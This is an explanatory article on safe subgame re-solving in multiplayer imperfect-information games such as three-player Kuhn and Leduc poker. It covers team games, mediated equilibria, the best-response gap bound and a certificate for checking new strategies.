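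### Teams and mediators

Researchers have recovered some guarantees by restricting how the players relate. In an adversarial team game, players with a common goal face an opposing side, so the game again has two sides with opposite interests. The remaining difficulty is that teammates may hold different private information. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert such a game, under mild assumptions, into a two-player game whose equilibria correspond to optimal coordinated play by the team.

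The converted game can be exponentially larger than the original. *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, Carminati and colleagues, 2022) adapted subgame solving to team games with an algorithm that avoids building the whole converted game. Like the two-player programs, it refines a blueprint during play, and it improved the team's strategies in a standard set of test games.

Another approach introduces a mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player at every decision. The recommendations form an extensive-form correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. In *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Ling and Fang (2022) let the mediator recompute its recommendations when play enters a subgame. They call the new recommendations safe if disobeying any one of them gains a player either nothing or no more than it would under the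 blueprint.

A player who considers disobeying before the subgames begin does not know which subgame will follow, so changes in several subgames can add up. The same problem arises when a program counts a gift in full in more than one subgame. Ling and Fang solve it by setting limits for each subgame in advance. Obeying must be worth at least a set minimum, and disobeying must be worth no more than a set maximum. They divide any slack in the blueprint equally among the decisions that can follow.

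A test of the method used a small version of Battleship where losing a ship costs twice as much as sinking one earns. In the largest game, with 36 subgames, re-solving one subgame raised its contribution to the players' combined payoff from −0.0123 to −0.0077. Re-solving all 36 would raise the combined payoff by 0.167. The proof covers games with two players, whose interests may overlap, and no chance events, so it does not apply to poker, where the deal is random. Poker players also have no mediator and are not allowed to form teams.

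### The best-response gap

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved a conditional guarantee for players who act independently. They do not measure the exploitability of one player's strategy. Instead, they consider a strategy profile, which contains a strategy for every player. Player p's best-response gain is

A_p(σ) = max u_p(τ, σ₋p) − u_p(σ),

where u_p is the player's average winnings, σ is the profile, σ₋p contains the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over every strategy τ that p could switch to. The best-response gap is the largest of these gains over all the players. It is zero in an equilibrium.

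In an informal test of this kind, two professionals each played separately against five copies of Pluribus. The copies all used the same method, while the professional could play differently. Both professionals lost, so the matches give no evidence of a positive gap.

A small gap means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. It does not limit what the program loses if someone changes strategy anyway, as in the example where 5 chips pass from the program to another opponent. Li and Huang note that exploitability has no standard definition for more than two players, and that the gap differs from measures of how much a strategy loses when other players deviate.

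The gap can rise after re-solving even in a two-player game where every margin is positive. In one of Li and Huang's examples, the opponent either quits or enters the subgame. If the opponent enters, the program either passes or takes.

| Opponent | Program | Program's winnings | Opponent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | No decision | −1 | +1 |
| Enter | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Enter | Take | +1 | −1 |

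In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the program passes. Each player could gain 1 by changing strategy, so the gap is 1. If re-solving changes the program's action to "take", the opponent's winnings fall to −1. The opponent could now gain 2 by quitting, so the gap rises to 2.

The 2014 theorem still holds, because it concerns only the program's exploitability. A perfect opponent quits and wins 1 against either strategy, so the program is no more exploitable than before. It also does better against the blueprint opponent. The gap has risen because entering was already a mistake by the opponent and is now a bigger one. The sum of the two players' best-response gains is 2 before and after the change. A larger gap therefore shows that the profile is further from equilibrium by this measure, but not necessarily that the program has become worse.

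### Value that passes between opponents

With three players, checking whether each opponent can win more than before is not enough to identify who has a new reason to change strategy. Li and Huang show this with a game in which the program and one opponent, here called Ben, act at the same time. The program chooses "keep" or "shift", and Ben chooses "stay" or "leave". The other opponent, Carla, makes no decisions.

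| Program | Ben | Program's winnings | Ben's winnings | Carla's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Stay or leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift | Stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Shift | Leave | −1 | 0 | +1 |

In the blueprint, the program plays "keep" and Ben stays. Nobody can gain by changing strategy, so the gap is 0. The program then re-solves and switches to "shift", which doesn't change its own winnings but moves 1 from Ben to Carla. Ben could now gain 1 by leaving, so the gap is 1.

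Ben's margin does not show this. The most he can earn after the change is 0, the same as his blueprint value, so his margin is 0. Carla's margin is −1, because she now earns 1 instead of 0. The program must also check Carla's winnings to detect that Ben has a reason to change strategy. In a two-player game, anything Ben lost would have gone to the program.

### The bound and its proof

Let σ⁰ be the blueprint profile and σ¹ the profile after the program changes its strategy inside one subgame. Li and Huang proved that

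Gap(σ¹) ≤ Gap(σ⁰) + A + Θ + Σ M_q + ε,

where the sum runs over the opponents. The four additional terms are:

- **Unrealized value, A.** This is the most the program could gain by changing its strategy inside the subgame while everyone else keeps to the blueprint. It is 1 in the game where the opponent can quit.
- **Structural tax, Θ.** This limits how much the players' combined winnings can change. It is 0 in poker without a fee for the house, because the winnings always add up to zero.
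- **Margin deficit, M_q.** For each hand that opponent q may hold, Li and Huang calculate how far the opponent's best value against the new strategy exceeds the blueprint value. They count only increases, weight each by the probability that the cards and the other players' strategies lead there, and add them up. In the example with three players, the deficit is 1 for Carla and 0 for Ben.
- **Solve error, ε.** This is the part of the unrealized value that the new strategy fails to gain.

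The proof uses the fact that a player's best-response gain is the most the player could earn minus what the player earns now. The most the program could earn stays the same because no other player has changed strategy. Its current earnings rise by A − ε, so its best-response gain changes by ε − A, which is never more than ε.

An opponent's best-response gain can increase because the most the opponent could earn rises, by no more than that opponent's margin deficit. It can also increase because the opponent's current winnings fall, as Ben's did. If the combined winnings are constant, the other players must have received whatever this opponent lost. The program received A − ε, and each other opponent received at most its own margin deficit. In total, the opponent's best-response gain therefore rises by at most A − ε + Σ M_q.

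If the combined winnings are not constant, the program's new strategy might cost an opponent money that nobody else receives. The structural tax covers this case. The full proof therefore gives a slightly stronger result, that the gap rises by at most

max(ε, A − ε + Σ M_q + Θ).

The bound applies to any new strategy for the program, however it was computed. But the program can only evaluate the bound after solving, because the margin deficits and the solve error depend on the solution. Under the 2014 theorem, by contrast, an exact solution of the two-player gadget game is always safe.

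### Why the standard gadget weights hands wrongly

The 2014 gadget deals hands with probabilities that don't depend on the opponents' earlier play. With two players, this gives the right weights for calculating the value of each of the opponent's hands. But with three players, the value of one opponent's hands also depends on how the other opponent has played.

Suppose Carla is equally likely to receive a strong hand or a weak one, and her blueprint strategy bets 90% of the time with the strong hand and 10% with the weak one. After she bets, Ben should expect a strong hand 90% of the time. The standard gadget deals her each hand half the time, regardless of her strategy. Ben's alternative payoff comes from the blueprint, where Carla usually has the strong hand after betting, but the gadget calculates his value for entering the subgame as if she had the weak hand half the time. Entering can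 therefore look too attractive even if the program has not changed its strategy.

Li and Huang found this error in three-player Kuhn poker with a blueprint whose gap was only 0.0014. Even when the program changed nothing, the gadget gave two opposing hands margins of −0.46 and −0.74, whereas exact best responses with the correct weights gave −0.093 and −0.0026. These hands were so rare that the opponents' total margin deficits were less than 0.0004.

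Including Carla's earlier play would correct the weights for Ben. But the weights for Carla's hands should include Ben's play and leave out her own, so no single set of weights can be right for both. Including everyone's play, as Pluribus does, gives no weight to hands the blueprint would never bring to the subgame, which is the weakness of unsafe solving. Li and Huang tried four sets of weights in ten situations from three-player Kuhn poker, and in all 40 cases at least one opponent had a negative margin in the gadget game.

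### Checking each new strategy

Li and Huang therefore let the program solve the subgame by any method and check the result afterwards. The program computes one exact best response inside the subgame for each opponent and uses these to calculate a limit on how much the gap could have risen. They call this limit a certificate. If it is within a chosen tolerance, the program plays the new strategy. Otherwise it keeps the blueprint.

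The version in their main tests also uses each player's best-response gain under the blueprint, computed in advance, which lets the program accept more changes. Suppose the blueprint's gap is 0.10 because one player could gain that much, and re-solving raises another player's best-response gain from 0.02 to 0.06. The gap is still 0.10, so the program can accept the new strategy.

Li and Huang tested the certificate in three-player versions of Kuhn poker, with four cards, and Leduc hold'em, with six. Their blueprints ranged from near-equilibrium strategies to ones with coarse abstractions or added random actions. They compared the best-response method, which gives the program the most profitable strategy against the other players' blueprints, with the standard gadget from 2014 and the corrected gadget, which weights hands by everyone's earlier play. Each method produced 56 new strategies in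 Kuhn and 540 in Leduc. They call a new strategy harmful if it raises the gap by more than 0.02 antes, which they also used as the tolerance.

| Game | Method | Harmful | Accepted by the certificate | Program's average gain (antes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response | 80% | 5% | 0.0164 |
| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% | 0.0082 |
| Kuhn | Corrected gadget | 20% | 43% | 0.0087 |
| Leduc | Best response | 12% | 80% | 0.0063 |
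| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% | 0.0031 |
| Leduc | Corrected gadget | 2% | 87% | 0.0034 |

The certificate accepted no harmful strategy. The theorem guarantees this, because a valid upper limit must exceed 0.02 whenever the true increase does. With the standard gadget, the harmless strategies that the certificate rejected made up about 30% of all new strategies in Kuhn and 12% in Leduc. With a tolerance of zero, the certificate accepted none of the standard gadget's strategies in Kuhn and 47% in Leduc.

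The average gains in the table are against opponents who keep to the blueprint, and they include strategies that failed the certificate's test, so they do not show how much of the benefit remains when the program uses the certificate. Li and Huang also tried moving only a quarter of the way from the blueprint to the standard gadget's solution. In Kuhn, this lowered the share of harmful strategies from 29% to 2% but cut the average gain from 0.0082 to 0.0020.

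A house fee makes the structural tax positive. With fees of up to 10% of the pot, the tax was at most 8.4% of the largest payoff in Kuhn poker and 0.7% in Leduc. The actual change in the players' combined winnings was much smaller.

### Cost and limits

In six-player Kuhn poker, computing the certificate took about 27 seconds, while solving the gadget game took about 170 minutes. The standard gadget raised the gap by more than the tolerance in 4 of 11 cases, and the certificate accepted the other 7. Computing the exact gap for the whole game took about as long as the certificate, so in games this small a program could measure the change directly. The certificate becomes useful when the subgame is a small part of the game. When Li and Huang enlarged the trunk and kept the subgame the same size, the certificate always took about 2 milliseconds, while the time for the exact calculation grew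 from 2 to 145 milliseconds.

Li and Huang suggest that programs such as Pluribus could add the certificate to their search. That would be difficult on the flop, because the theorem requires subgames that run to the end of the hand. If the search stops early, an opponent's best response may not be among the available continuations, and the program could underestimate the margin deficits. They describe this as the main open problem. Pluribus does solve to the end of the hand on the turn and river, but it groups hands in later rounds and considers few bet sizes. Finding an exact best response there would take far more computation than in Kuhn or Leduc.

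The theorem also covers changes to only one player's strategy at a time. If the same player re-solves several times in a hand, the bounds for each step add up. Li and Huang tried three successive re-solves in 14 small games and found no sign that the errors grew from one step to the next. When several players re-solve independently, as the five copies of Pluribus did, each would need to know the others' current strategies to calculate the bound, but in a real game it can only estimate them.
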